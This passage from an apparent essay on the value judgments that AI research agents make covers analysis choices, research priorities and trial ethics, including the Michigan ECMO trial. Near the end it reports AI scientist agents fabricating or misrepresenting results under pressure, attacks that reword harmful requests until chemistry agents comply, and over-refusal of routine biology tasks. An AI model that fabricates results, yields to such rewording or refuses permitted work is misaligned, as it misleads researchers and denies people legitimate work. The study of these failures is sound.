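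Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief, for example that immigration strengthens or weakens support for the welfare state, and asked all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The agents tended to reach conclusions that matched the beliefs they were given. On immigration, the gap between agents given opposing beliefs was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any connection between immigration and attitudes to welfare.

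The length of the work may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Each of Miao and colleagues' agents fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report. The two groups had nearly identical results after the first round, but the gap grew every few rounds and again when the agents chose what to report. In one case, two agents with opposing beliefs both found a slightly negative effect of immigration. One took the result as evidence, while the other suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and tried another model. A careful analyst could reasonably do either, but each agent's belief had influenced when it stopped checking. A drug project would have far more than ten rounds in which this could happen.

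An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 per cent of the reports. For 31 of a sample of 40 reports, most of the human experts who read the report passed it. Reading the reports would therefore not have helped a regulator much.

An agent's results can also depend on which model a company uses. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents, all running Anthropic's Claude models, the same instructions and ten years of trading data for a large American investment fund. Most of the agents running the Sonnet model (87 per cent) chose one accepted measure of market efficiency, while every agent running the Opus model chose another. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by about 6 per cent a year, while those that measured it in shares found that it fell by nearly 5 per cent.

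Having the agents review each other's work left the spread of their results almost unchanged. When Gao and Xiao showed them the five top-rated reports, many agents switched methods and their results often converged, but mostly because the agents copied what they had read. If a drug company asked several agents to agree on a toxicity estimate, their agreement might therefore be weak evidence that the estimate is right.

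### Whether the models' choices show a tolerance for risk

These experiments measured habits of analysis, which are not quite the same as attitudes to risk. Counting shares answers a different question from counting dollars, and an agent could prefer one without any view on which errors are worse. A mistake about red cards also hurts nobody in the experiment. None of the three AI studies varied how much harm a wrong answer would do, so the results do not show how a model would weigh a missed danger against a lost benefit.

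Researchers could measure this by giving agents the rat data with one sentence changed. Some agents would read that the drug is for dying patients, and others that it is for healthy people with a high genetic risk. An agent with sensible values should be slower to exclude the outlier rat when the drug is for healthy people. Its choices should not change if it instead reads that the company hopes for quick approval. Comparing the two effects would show whether the agent was responding to who would take the drug or to the tone of the request. Researchers could run the same test on the size of the safety margin and the number of checks the agent runs before it stops.

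### Which of the three views the evidence fits

On the only-new-knowledge view, AI systems will set these small tolerances about as well as a careful person would. The experiments partly support this, since the agents mostly made choices that human experts accept. But careful people disagreed on the football question, so a system can imitate them perfectly and still reach either answer. The answer a patient gets may then depend on a sentence in the instructions or on which of two models from the same company is used. Sonnet and Opus differed even though their instructions were the same, so a defender of the view can't explain all the variation by saying that the agents with beliefs were only following instructions and that a company would give neutral ones.

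The experiments give little support to the new-questions view, which implies that existing values cannot settle some of the tolerances. Statisticians have argued for decades about outliers and control variables, and people know why they care about nerve damage. The closest thing to a new question is how many undetected mistakes to accept in a project of a million steps, which nobody has had to decide before. But people can approach that by asking how likely the finished drug is to hurt someone, and they already have views about that.

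The separation view predicts that people, perhaps with help from machines, can list the choices and see which ones matter. The evidence for this is better than one might expect. Gao and Xiao later built a system in which one agent lists every choice in a published study, a second rejects the indefensible options before anyone has seen a result, and others run and check the remaining combinations. They applied it to ten management papers, and in each the first agent found between 10 and 28 decisions, with a total of 138 to 266 options. Each assessment cost between 28 and 96 dollars.

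Often only a few of the choices mattered much. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58 per cent of the analyses that used the original definition of the outcome, but in only 2 per cent of those that used an alternative. The published papers mostly did not mention their most important choices. The separation view is more workable when few choices matter, because an AI system that logs its choices and reruns the analysis would need to bring people only those that change the answer. In the rat example, the regulators would receive all four predictions and decide whether they fear missed nerve damage enough to adopt the one that breaks their limit.

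Writing choices down can also reduce the disagreement. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the documented method of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it where they saw fit. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. This was one method from one study, but it shows that the choices left unwritten need not matter much.

Miao and colleagues propose a further check, the m-value, which is the probability that an analysis picked from a large pool of acceptable ones would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. For the immigration question, they built the pool by having agents log thousands of analyses, at a cost of about 100 dollars. Of the analyses that human researchers had reported, 13.5 per cent gave results as extreme as the most extreme 5 per cent of the pool, which Miao and colleagues take as a sign of selective reporting.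 About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that never appeared in the pool, which may explain some of the excess. A correct result can also have a low m-value, for example when a toxicologist uses a more sensitive test than everyone else and finds damage that the others missed.

Listing the decisions becomes harder when one analysis feeds into another. With 28 decisions and only two options for each, there are more than 268 million combinations. Gao and Xiao therefore had an agent judge which decisions mattered most, varied four to eight of them per paper, and mostly held the others at a default. A cancer project would contain hundreds of analyses, each with its own list. Safety regulators face a milder form of the problem. HSE expects companies to consider only the workplace hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm, because it thinks considering every hazard would be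 a largely useless burden. That is sensible for a factory, where people have a fair idea of what can go wrong, but when superhuman AI does the research, they may have to ask an AI system what is foreseeable.

The system's list may also be incomplete. In the trading study, none of the 150 AI agents chose a method of estimation that 58 per cent of human teams had used in an earlier version of the experiment, although the wording of the agents' instructions may partly explain this. Gao and Xiao could notice the omission because human researchers had done similar work. Where no human has done the work, a regulator who receives four predictions about nerve damage can choose between them, but would probably not notice that a fifth was missing.

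## Research priorities: which questions are pursued

A regulator who cannot tell that an analysis omits a prediction is even less likely to notice a question that nobody investigated. In every project, researchers leave out most of the questions they could ask, and choosing among them requires judgments about what matters as well as knowledge of the facts. Defenders of the value-free ideal accept this, and do not object when a charity funds research on childhood leukaemia because it cares about children. With AI, the dispute is about whether people still make the choice when a system proposes, ranks and drops leads thousands of times a day.

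### What makes a question worth pursuing

Philosophers use the term "pursuit-worthiness" for how much a hypothesis or project deserves time and money, which is different from how likely it is to be true. A hypothesis that is almost certainly true may not be worth even an afternoon's work. An unlikely hypothesis can be well worth pursuing if it is cheap to test and would save many lives if it were true.

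Suppose the AI system in the cancer project has narrowed its search to two proteins and can work on only one. A drug against protein A has a 20 per cent chance of reaching patients. It would help 10,000 people a year with a cancer that usually kills within a year, all of them in rich countries. A drug against protein B has an 8 per cent chance, but it would help 30,000 people a year with a slower cancer, 18,000 of them in poor countries. Both drugs would cost the same to develop and would extend each patient's life by the same number of months.

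A simple score for each target is its chance of success multiplied by the number of patients, with some patients counting for more than others:

score = p × Σ (number of patients in a group × weight of that group).

| How the system ranks the targets | Score of A | Score of B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success only | 0.20 | 0.08 | A |
| Expected number of patients helped | 2,000 | 2,400 | B |
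| The same, but a severely ill patient counts 1.5 times | 3,000 | 2,400 | A |
| The same again, and a poorer patient counts twice | 3,000 | 3,840 | B |
| Expected revenue, if a poorer patient can pay a quarter of the price | 2,000 | 1,320 | A |

If poorer patients get no extra weight, A ranks above B once a severely ill patient counts more than 1.2 times as much as the others. If severely ill patients count 1.5 times as much, B ranks above A again once a poorer patient counts more than about 1.42 times as much. These differences in weight are small, and reasonable people disagree by more than that. In the last row, a system that looks for the most profitable drug will rank the targets as if poorer patients mattered less, even if nobody has decided that they do.

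New knowledge can sometimes settle the order. If better biology showed that B's chance of success was 15 per cent, B would come first in every row except the top one, and people with quite different values could agree on it. A superhuman system should be much better than any chemist at estimating such chances. At 8 per cent, however, the order depends on the weights, and a more exact estimate would not help.

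### How Google's Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that does this kind of ranking. The system consists of several AI agents that all run on Google's Gemini language model.

1. A scientist writes down a research goal in ordinary language, with any constraints and preferences. An automated check rejects goals that look unsafe.
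2. The system turns the goal into a research plan, which includes the criteria for judging hypotheses.
3. One agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses.
4. Another agent reviews them, much as a referee reviews papers for a journal. A quick initial review discards those that look flawed, already known or otherwise unsuitable, and the rest get a fuller review with a literature search.
5. The surviving hypotheses enter a tournament. Each starts with 1,200 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use, and gains or loses points as it wins or loses against others. For the leading hypotheses, a language model simulates a scientific debate and then picks the better of the two. Lower-ranked ones get a single quick comparison.
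6. Another agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or improving the leaders, and these have to compete as well. A further agent looks for patterns in the debates and adds its advice to the other agents' instructions.
7. The scientist receives a ranked list and an overview of promising directions.

Google's developers chose five default criteria: fit with the scientist's goal, plausibility, novelty, testability and safety. The scientist can add others or adapt these to the goal. The tournament debates focus on novelty, correctness and testability. The default list omits the number of patients, the severity of their illness and their income, so these factors count only if the scientist mentions them or a model applies them unprompted.

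Models do sometimes take a similar consideration into account. When the system reviewed a proposal to test a compound called KIRA6 against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, it recommended a test partly because of the idea's "potential clinical significance". The only-new-knowledge view predicts this, since a system that has read a great deal of medicine should know that medicine is meant to help patients. But A and B are both clinically significant, so knowing this does not help to choose between them.

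An Elo rating also doesn't show why a hypothesis succeeds. Under the standard formula, a hypothesis rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64 per cent of their matches, but it could do so by being more novel or by being easier to test. When these qualities conflict, the model has to weigh them in each debate, and the scientist sees only the final rating.

Similar tournaments use other criteria. *EvoScientist* (2026) scores ideas on novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity. *EvoSci* (2026) tells a language model that a top AI conference accepted one of two ideas and rejected the other, and asks it to pick the winner. The model therefore has to guess a committee's decision, and real committees are inconsistent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, judged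 the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

In Google's own trials, people still made the largest choices. They chose cancer as a field and leukaemia as the disease for the laboratory tests. The system worked from a list of 2,300 approved drugs, and oncologists picked five of its top 30 candidates for leukaemia to test on cells. Three of the five inhibited the cells' growth. In the leukaemia study, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal for drug combinations, and the final review took about three hours.

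However, the oncologists could choose only from the list they received. It did not include a drug that the system had ranked 31st, or one that an agent had discarded in its initial review. The system also drops potentially unsafe hypotheses without showing them to the user, which is sensible for a hypothesis about a nerve agent but harder to defend when the judgment is close. Google does log all of the system's activity, so someone with a reason to check could search the rejects for a good lead.

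### How recommendations steer research

In *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2025 preprint, revised 2026), the philosopher Donal Khosrowi argues that the system's influence on research goes beyond the leads it drops. He distinguishes systems that carry out a task people have set, such as AlphaFold, from systems that help set the agenda by predicting discoveries or recommending research. Developers often present the second kind as forecasting tools and test how accurately they predict. Khosrowi thinks this is a mistake, because a useful recommendation changes what researchers do.

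Khosrowi compares such systems to an economic model that predicts a bank will run short of money. Customers read the prediction and withdraw their savings, so the bank runs short. Similarly, a system might predict that protein A will be next year's big topic, and laboratories might then rush to study it. The prediction would come true even if protein B had been the better choice. Developers avoid this problem when they test a system on old papers, which it could not have influenced. Once scientists start to follow its advice, however, its predictions may be accurate only because scientists follow them. To find out whether the advice is good, researchers would have to know what scientists would have done without it, and Khosrowi thinks finding that out would take sophisticated experiments.

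A system might help people by speeding up work they would have done anyway, pointing them to good projects they would have missed, or saving them from bad ones. It could also draw them into projects that are not worth the effort, or away from good ideas they would have had on their own. Khosrowi objects that developers have neither the evidence to tell which effects are larger nor an agreed standard for a worthwhile project. He does not claim that the harm will outweigh the benefit.

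He also objects to inferring "scientists should study this" from "scientists will probably study this". A system trained on published papers may predict that two ideas will soon be combined because they fit well, because the field has plenty of money, or because two well-connected laboratories already work together. Developers of a system that recommends research have to choose what it should look for, and that choice expresses values. A system that looks for future citations will favour different work from one that looks for surprises.

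In one of his examples, Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn asked 110 research group leaders to rate 4,400 AI-generated ideas by how interesting they were. Nearly a quarter scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Gu and Krenn then trained programs to predict the ratings of new ideas. These predictions would be useful to a group leader looking for a project, but an idea can interest group leaders without doing much for anyone else, and a dull improvement to an existing drug might help a great many people.

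One could fairly object that none of this is new, since grant committees also follow fashions and famous professors have always influenced what younger scientists work on. Khosrowi replies that automation spreads the same flaw much more widely, though he admits that flaws in a machine often seem easier to fix than flaws in people. His reply is convincing if thousands of laboratories use the same two or three systems, but less so if one drug company uses a system that its competitors do not have.

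### AI use and the range of topics

There is some evidence that science narrows when scientists use AI. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 41 million papers in the natural sciences, using a language model to identify those that relied on AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a drop of nearly 5 per cent in the range of topics scientists collectively studied and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. Work that used AI tended to concentrate in areas with plentiful data.

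The study compared scientists who chose to use AI with others who did not, so the tools may not have caused all of the difference. Most of the papers used AI to analyse data, not to pick a topic. And narrower science isn't necessarily worse, because scientists might be dropping topics that deserved to be dropped. Still, the result suggests that research priorities can shift without anyone deciding to shift them, since each scientist may have had a good reason to work on topics that had data. Gottweis and colleagues warn that systems like theirs could make research directions more alike.

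In the cancer project, the amount of available data could determine whether the system chooses A or B. Hospitals in rich countries have probably sequenced many more tumours of the kind that A drives. The system would then have more evidence about A, so hypotheses about A would look better supported and win more debates. Poorer patients would lose out even though the system did not explicitly give them less weight.

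### What agents did with a question that people had chosen

In their own experiment, Kirgis and colleagues let people choose the research question and left everything else to AI agents. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so that the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new tabular data differ from the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credit. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would grade conference submissions.

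The agents did all of the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired their computing environments and produced complete papers with almost no technical help. Even so, the researchers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Both agents began well. The original authors found their first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents soon gave up the more ambitious ones after quick tests on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods, and it settled on one after five. David Africa, one of the original authors, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The other agent could not build a detector that worked, so it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. (The experiment required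 a paper and did not let an agent give up, which may have encouraged this.)

Much of the failure looks like poor judgment about what matters. Engineering skill was evidently not the problem. The agents could call on AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that human experts later identified, including the hand-picked data. But the reviewers listed these serious faults among many small ones, and the agents gave them all about the same weight. The agents added caveats when they needed a better experiment. This resembles the gap between knowing what people value and acting on it, though the agents' own reviewers never accepted a draft, so those reviewers may reject everything. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

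The agents also failed in more ordinary ways, such as forgetting instructions, exceeding the page limit and leaving more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues disagree about the main cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others think the agents reasoned badly or became stuck on an early belief. The agents' poor judgment was about epistemic values, such as how much evidence a claim needs and which result would be interesting, and nobody tested whether they would choose a problem that helps the right people.

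Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. Several core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, as they point out. A second run on the table question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research. Better models may well avoid these mistakes, since a system can learn which experiments convince reviewers from examples. It is less clear which examples would teach it how to choose between A and B.

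### How much a stated goal leaves open

Optimists can reply that a system's priorities follow from the goals people give it. Once someone has decided to go to the airport, the best route is a factual question, and a driver who picks it has not overridden the passenger's values. OpenAI's statement in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities is consistent with this view.

This reply is correct if the goal includes the weights. If the drug company tells the system to help as many patients as possible, counting severely ill patients 1.5 times and poorer patients twice, then target B ranks first and the system doesn't need to make a value judgment to choose between the two targets. But an instruction only to develop a cancer drug is compatible with every row of the table.

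A more specific goal still leaves many choices to the system. Suppose the company chooses protein B itself and leaves only the chemistry to the system. One promising compound works as a pill, and another works slightly better but has to be given by infusion. Many clinics in poor countries could hand out the pill but not give the infusion. If the system ranks compounds by their effect on tumours, it will drop the pill, and the treatment won't reach many of the patients the company chose B to help. The Robot Scientist's cost rule had a similar effect on a smaller scale, because it selected the next experiment by price.

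Khosrowi sees four problems with the idea that people set the goals and values and the system does the rest. People often can't tell which values a system's recommendations already contain. They may be in too much of a hurry to think about this, especially if their rivals are using the same tools. Most existing systems have no place to enter values. He makes a partial exception for Google's system, which accepts detailed goals, but he suspects its many internal rounds may bring in further values that are hard to detect. Finally, people often discover what they value only as the research goes on.

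Adding a place to enter values should be easy, since a language model can read a sentence about poorer patients as easily as one about proteins. Hidden values are harder to fix, but researchers could test for them by running the same ranking several times with different stated weights and checking whether the order changes as those weights imply it should. If B stays in second place even when poorer patients count ten times as much, something other than the stated weights is deciding the order. The system could also report the weights at which its ranking would flip, such as the severity weight of 1.2, and leave the choice to the company. The company couldn't read such reports for thousands of decisions a day, but most dropped leads are probably bad on any weights, so the system would only need to report the others.

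The system has certainly read enough about severity and poverty to know that both matter, but a health ministry, a patients' charity and a company's shareholders would weight them differently. The system could know all three positions without knowing whose weights to use. This is a problem for defenders of the only-new-knowledge view, who might prefer to have the system fill in the weights from what it has learned about people. But the disagreement over weights is an old one about familiar values, so it gives the new-questions view little support.

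The hardest problem to solve in advance is that people discover some of their values along the way. Suppose the company has written down its weights, and a year later the system finds that a drug against B would also prevent the cancer in healthy people who carry a certain gene. The weights do not cover whether preventing a case counts as much as treating one, so somebody has to decide. The system can stop and ask, or it can choose a figure and carry on with the ranking. Unless someone has told it to report such gaps, the company may have to read the logs to find out which it did.

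## Experimental ethics: what may be done to find out

If a system guesses at a missing weight when it designs a trial, the guess affects the trial's patients immediately, whereas a guess made when ranking research targets may affect patients years later. Medicine has written rules on consent, acceptable risk and review by ethics committees, and any large language model has been trained on many of them. But a trial also contains statistical rules, which can settle moral questions that the written rules leave open. The best-known case is a small trial on newborn babies in the 1980s.

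### Twelve babies in Michigan

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps a patient's blood through an artificial lung so that their own lungs can rest. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, report that three hospitals had tried it on 55 newborns close to death, 56 per cent of whom survived. The University of Michigan team wanted stronger evidence from a randomised trial, but was "reluctant to withhold a lifesaving treatment from alternate patients" just to follow the usual method.

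They chose a rule called randomised play-the-winner, which works like drawing balls from an urn.

1. The urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. For each baby, the statisticians draw a ball and put it back.
2. If a baby survives on ECMO or dies on conventional treatment, they add an ECMO ball. If a baby dies on ECMO or survives on conventional treatment, they add a conventional ball.
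3. Once they have added ten balls of one kind, the drawing stops and every later baby gets that treatment.

The first baby was randomly assigned to ECMO and survived. The second was assigned to conventional treatment and died, which made the odds 3 to 1 in favour of ECMO for the third. The next eight babies were all assigned to ECMO. Random assignment then stopped, and two more babies received ECMO without it. All eleven babies who received ECMO survived.

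When every outcome favours ECMO, as it did here, baby number i faces an urn with i ECMO balls and one conventional ball. Its chance of conventional treatment is therefore 1/(i + 1), and the expected number of babies out of ten who get conventional treatment is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11 ≈ 2.0.

Tossing a coin for each baby would have put an expected 5 on conventional treatment. The urn's drawback was weak evidence, because it had a 36 per cent chance of putting one baby or none on that treatment. Bartlett and colleagues later wrote that starting with two or three pairs of balls would have been better. Three pairs would have raised the expected number on conventional treatment to about 3.1 and cut the chance of one or none to 13 per cent. This sounder comparison would have given about one more baby a treatment on which the team expected nine in ten to die. The number of balls looks like a technical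 detail, and the doctors treating the babies did not know it.

The rule also needed a definition of winning. A baby whose lungs recovered counted as a success for ECMO, even if it had other serious problems. One of the eleven had a brain haemorrhage that left severe damage, and died at 18 months. Two others died later of conditions they were born with.

The team asked parents for consent only after the draw, and only if their baby had drawn ECMO. The design did not require anyone to ask the parents of the baby who drew conventional treatment. Bartlett and colleagues wanted to spare distraught families a confusing choice they might later blame themselves for. The university's review board approved the study. According to *Pediatric ECMO Research*, this trial and a second American one caused controversy over randomisation and consent.

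### What the later trials found

Bartlett and colleagues concluded that the study proved ECMO's benefit. Critics objected that the study had only one comparison baby, who was the most severely ill in the study, according to *Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* (2009). The team replied that past patients also served as a comparison, because its entry criteria had selected babies with at least an 80 per cent risk of dying.

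How convincing this is depends on what one believed beforehand. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, find that ECMO was probably better under every starting assumption they tried. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) allows that ECMO may have made no difference, and concludes that stopping was sensible only for someone who had thought this unlikely from the start.

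Two later trials compared more babies. The Boston figures come from *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease*, and the British ones from *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996).

| Trial | Survived with ECMO | Survived with conventional treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | 11 of 11 | 0 of 1 |
| Boston, 1989 | 28 of 29 | 6 of 10 |
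| United Kingdom, 1996 | 63 of 93 | 38 of 92 |

The British trial gave babies roughly equal odds of either treatment, and stopped early when an independent committee saw a clear advantage for ECMO. By then, 54 of the 92 babies allocated to conventional treatment had died. If those 92 had died at the same rate as the ECMO group, about 30 would have died, or 24 fewer.

Macrae and Field (2016) say in *Our study 20 years on* that the poor quality of the two American trials held back the wider use of ECMO. Babies outside the United States may have died because the Michigan trial protected its own patients so well that it convinced few other doctors. Adaptive allocation was only part of the reason. *Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* simulated trials with nearly the British survival rates, and the urn rule had on average about a 97 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The Michigan trial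 started with too few balls in its urn and stopped too soon to have anything like that chance.

### Present patients and future ones

Statisticians now have many rules of this kind, which Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020) review in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*. One family has an explicit setting for how strongly to favour the treatment that is ahead. If P is the current probability that the new treatment is better, the next patient gets it with probability

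P^c / (P^c + (1 − P)^c).

Suppose the cancer drug is 90 per cent likely to be better than the standard treatment. Of the next 100 patients, 50 get the treatment that is probably worse at c = 0, 25 at c = 0.5, and 10 at c = 1. A higher c usually makes the final comparison less certain, and it can also leave more of the trial's patients on the worse treatment than on the better one. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations of 200-patient trials in which, for some success rates, c = 1 had up to a 43 per cent chance of sending over 20 more patients to the worse treatment than to the better one.

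Trial size involves the same trade-off. Suppose 2,000 people in total will need one of two drugs. The better drug works for 50 per cent of patients and the worse one for 40 per cent, but nobody knows which is which. A trial gives each drug to equal numbers of patients, and the rest of the 2,000 then get whichever did better.

| | 50 patients per drug | 200 patients per drug |
|---|---|---|
| Trial patients who get the worse drug | 50 | 200 |
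| Chance that the trial picks the worse drug | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Later patients expected to get the worse drug | 297 | 35 |
| Total | 347 | 235 |

The larger trial is better if all patients count equally, but the smaller one is better if a trial patient counts more than about 1.75 times as much as a later one. One might give trial patients more weight because doctors owe more to the patients in front of them, or weigh everyone equally because later patients are just as ill. The number of people who will need the drug, which Robertson and colleagues call the patient horizon, is a matter of fact, but how much weight to give trial patients is a value judgment that no further data about the drugs would settle.

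A trial design can set this weight without anyone mentioning patients. Sokolova and colleagues computed designs that were optimal by a chosen measure of benefit and cost. These needed 14 to 26 patients per treatment, compared with 42 to 100 for the alternatives, but were substantially less likely to detect a real benefit. Changing the cost assigned to each further stage of the trial changed how much certainty was lost. The researchers argue that the ordinary formula for sample size also contains a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, even if its users never state it.

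### What an ethics committee sees

If the AI system in the cancer project designed all its own experiments and submitted them for approval, a committee would see only part of each choice. The rest could easily stay hidden in the code.

| Choice | What the committee sees | What may stay in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule | That there is one, and usually its threshold | What counts as success, and the cost given to each further patient |
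| Placebo arm | That some patients will get no active drug | How their odds of getting it change as results come in |
| Animal numbers | The number in each protocol | The smallest harm the system tries to detect, and how many protocols will follow |
| Consent | The form that patients sign | When the system asks, and what the odds are on that day |

Halving the smallest harm that an experiment can reliably detect roughly quadruples the number of animals it needs. In an example from Sokolova and colleagues, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes 214 subjects, 0.1 takes 857, and 0.05 takes 3,426. A committee that sees only the final number can check the arithmetic without discussing whether the smaller harm was worth detecting.

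Adaptive rules also make consent harder. Patients who join late have a better chance of being assigned the better treatment than those who join early, and telling patients the current odds of each assignment reveals which treatment is ahead. Robertson and colleagues note that even statisticians have found the consequences of these rules hard to understand.

Their review also reports a sensible proposal in which people first decide how to balance present patients against future ones, a statistician finds the most efficient design for that balance, and people then reconsider the balance in light of what the design requires. This applies the separation view to trials, and it should work well as long as the choice comes down to a few numbers such as c. An AI system could show a committee what each value of c would mean for the next hundred patients. Someone has to require this information, because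 a protocol can accurately describe the method as "response-adaptive randomisation" without including it.

### Whether AI research agents notice ethical limits

Defenders of the only-new-knowledge view can reply that research ethics is unusually well documented. The papers on the two American ECMO trials alone have over a thousand citations, and a model may have read more of that debate than any committee member. If the reply is right, models should at least handle the cases experts agree on.

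Early tests mostly concerned physical danger and misuse. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) gave 19 models 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. No model was flawless, and the models adapted poorly to complex situations. *SafeScientist* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 240 high-risk research tasks in six fields, plus 120 scenarios about the risks of particular scientific tools. *SciTrace* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, lists four types of risk: malicious requests, concealed harm, unintended consequences and danger that builds up over several uses of tools.

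Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested research ethics more directly in *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists*. They wrote 18 pairs of tasks that differed only in the detail that made a request acceptable or not. In one pair, a researcher wants to go ahead with a human study that an ethics board has approved in one task but not in the other. The models answered multiple-choice questions, sometimes after a message pressuring them. The 18 model variants scored between 60.9 and 72.8 out of 100, and neither larger models nor those that reasoned at length did reliably better.

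| Average score | No pressure | Impersonal pressure, such as an urgent system notice | Pressure from a named senior colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests involving misconduct | 74.8 | 73.5 | 68.8 |
| Legitimate requests | 75.3 | 61.4 | 65.2 |

Under pressure, the models gave in to authority somewhat more often, but their judgment of legitimate requests suffered more. Models that misidentified the ethical problem chose the right action at least as often as those that identified it. Tripathi and colleagues tested the models without the tools and long assignments of a research agent, and some of these models now have successors.

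Agents in longer tasks show similar faults. In *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), AI scientist agents under pressure to complete a task fabricated or misrepresented results in 34.2 per cent of 231 runs. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) found in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* that building a model into a chemistry agent can make it comply with plainly harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The newest model they tested still refused the requests as written. But an attack that repeatedly reworded the requests succeeded on 2 per cent of them when the model was used alone and on 8 to 30 per cent when it was part of an agent.

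Refusing more often is not a solution. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and software on 61 routine biology tasks and 46 that concealed a hazard. The combinations refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the providers' automatic filters, which act before the agent has reasoned about the task.

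These results count against the claim that models reliably apply well-documented ethics, though better training may fix much of this. There is also a problem with using such tests to support the only-new-knowledge view. Tripathi and colleagues chose cases with clear answers, on which their expert reviewers agreed almost perfectly, but nobody could write such an answer key for the value of c. The closest evidence is a study cited in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), in which language models could identify ethical issues in case studies but were worse at assessing placebo use and risks to participants. *EthicAlly* (2025), which describes a prototype assistant for ethics review, warns that a model may interpret the same proposal slightly differently each time.

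### The Zurich experiment

One of the clearest rules in research ethics is that people should agree to take part in research, yet researchers at the University of Zurich broke it. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them, disclosed that the researchers had secretly experimented on its users for several months. Language models had written more than 1,700 comments under invented identities, including that of a rape survivor, and users did not know they were arguing with a machine. For some replies, a model first inferred the user's age, sex and politics from earlier posts.

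A university ethics committee reviewed the plan beforehand. It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The moderators said the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

The models' instructions reportedly stated that the users had given informed consent. If so, even a model that cared deeply about consent could have written the comments in good faith. People decided to deceive, so the case is weak evidence that models failed to learn research ethics. It does show that a model's learned ethics protects subjects only if the model has true information about them. It also shows that a committee's review may not cover the experiment researchers go on to run.

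### Speed, scale and experiments that no committee can follow

An AI system could revise an experiment many times in the weeks it takes a committee to review one version. The committee could instead approve a rule for making revisions, as Michigan's review board did when it approved the urn. It would then have to examine the rule's settings closely, because it would not review the individual changes.

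If a system submits 500 protocols that use 40 rats each, a committee can read every one carefully and find it reasonable without anyone deciding whether the whole project is worth 20,000 rats. Committees could limit the total number of animals in advance, much as aviation regulators do for accidents. The values involved are familiar, so this is mainly a problem of organisation.

Experiments that people can't understand are harder to review. An ethics committee has to weigh what subjects go through against what researchers will learn. It can usually judge how much a procedure will hurt patients or rats without understanding the theory behind it, though simulated brains would be harder to assess. But if no person understands the science, the committee has to rely on the AI system's own estimate of how valuable the knowledge will be. The system would then be both the applicant and the expert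 referee. A second AI system could check the estimate, but the committee would have to trust that system too.

Research ethics also treats randomising patients as fair when there is clinical equipoise, which Robertson and colleagues describe as honest professional disagreement among expert clinicians about which treatment is better. Suppose an AI system is 97 per cent sure that its drug beats the standard treatment, while doctors, who can't follow its reasons, are divided. Under this rule, a trial with equal odds is fair, even though by the system's estimate the half of patients given the standard treatment will almost certainly get the worse one. The rule leaves open whether the system counts as one of the experts.

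The Michigan team faced much the same question. It expected 90 per cent of babies to survive with ECMO and 10 per cent without, while many doctors elsewhere had doubts. In Britain, 41 per cent survived without ECMO. The British babies met different entry criteria, so this does not prove the team's estimate wrong, but it is a reason for confident experimenters to be careful. After four decades, people still disagree about how many babies the team should have given the treatment it distrusted. An AI can learn both sides of that argument, but it would still have to choose the odds of assigning each treatment, or ask someone who could make that choice.

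## Side effects: what may be changed along the way

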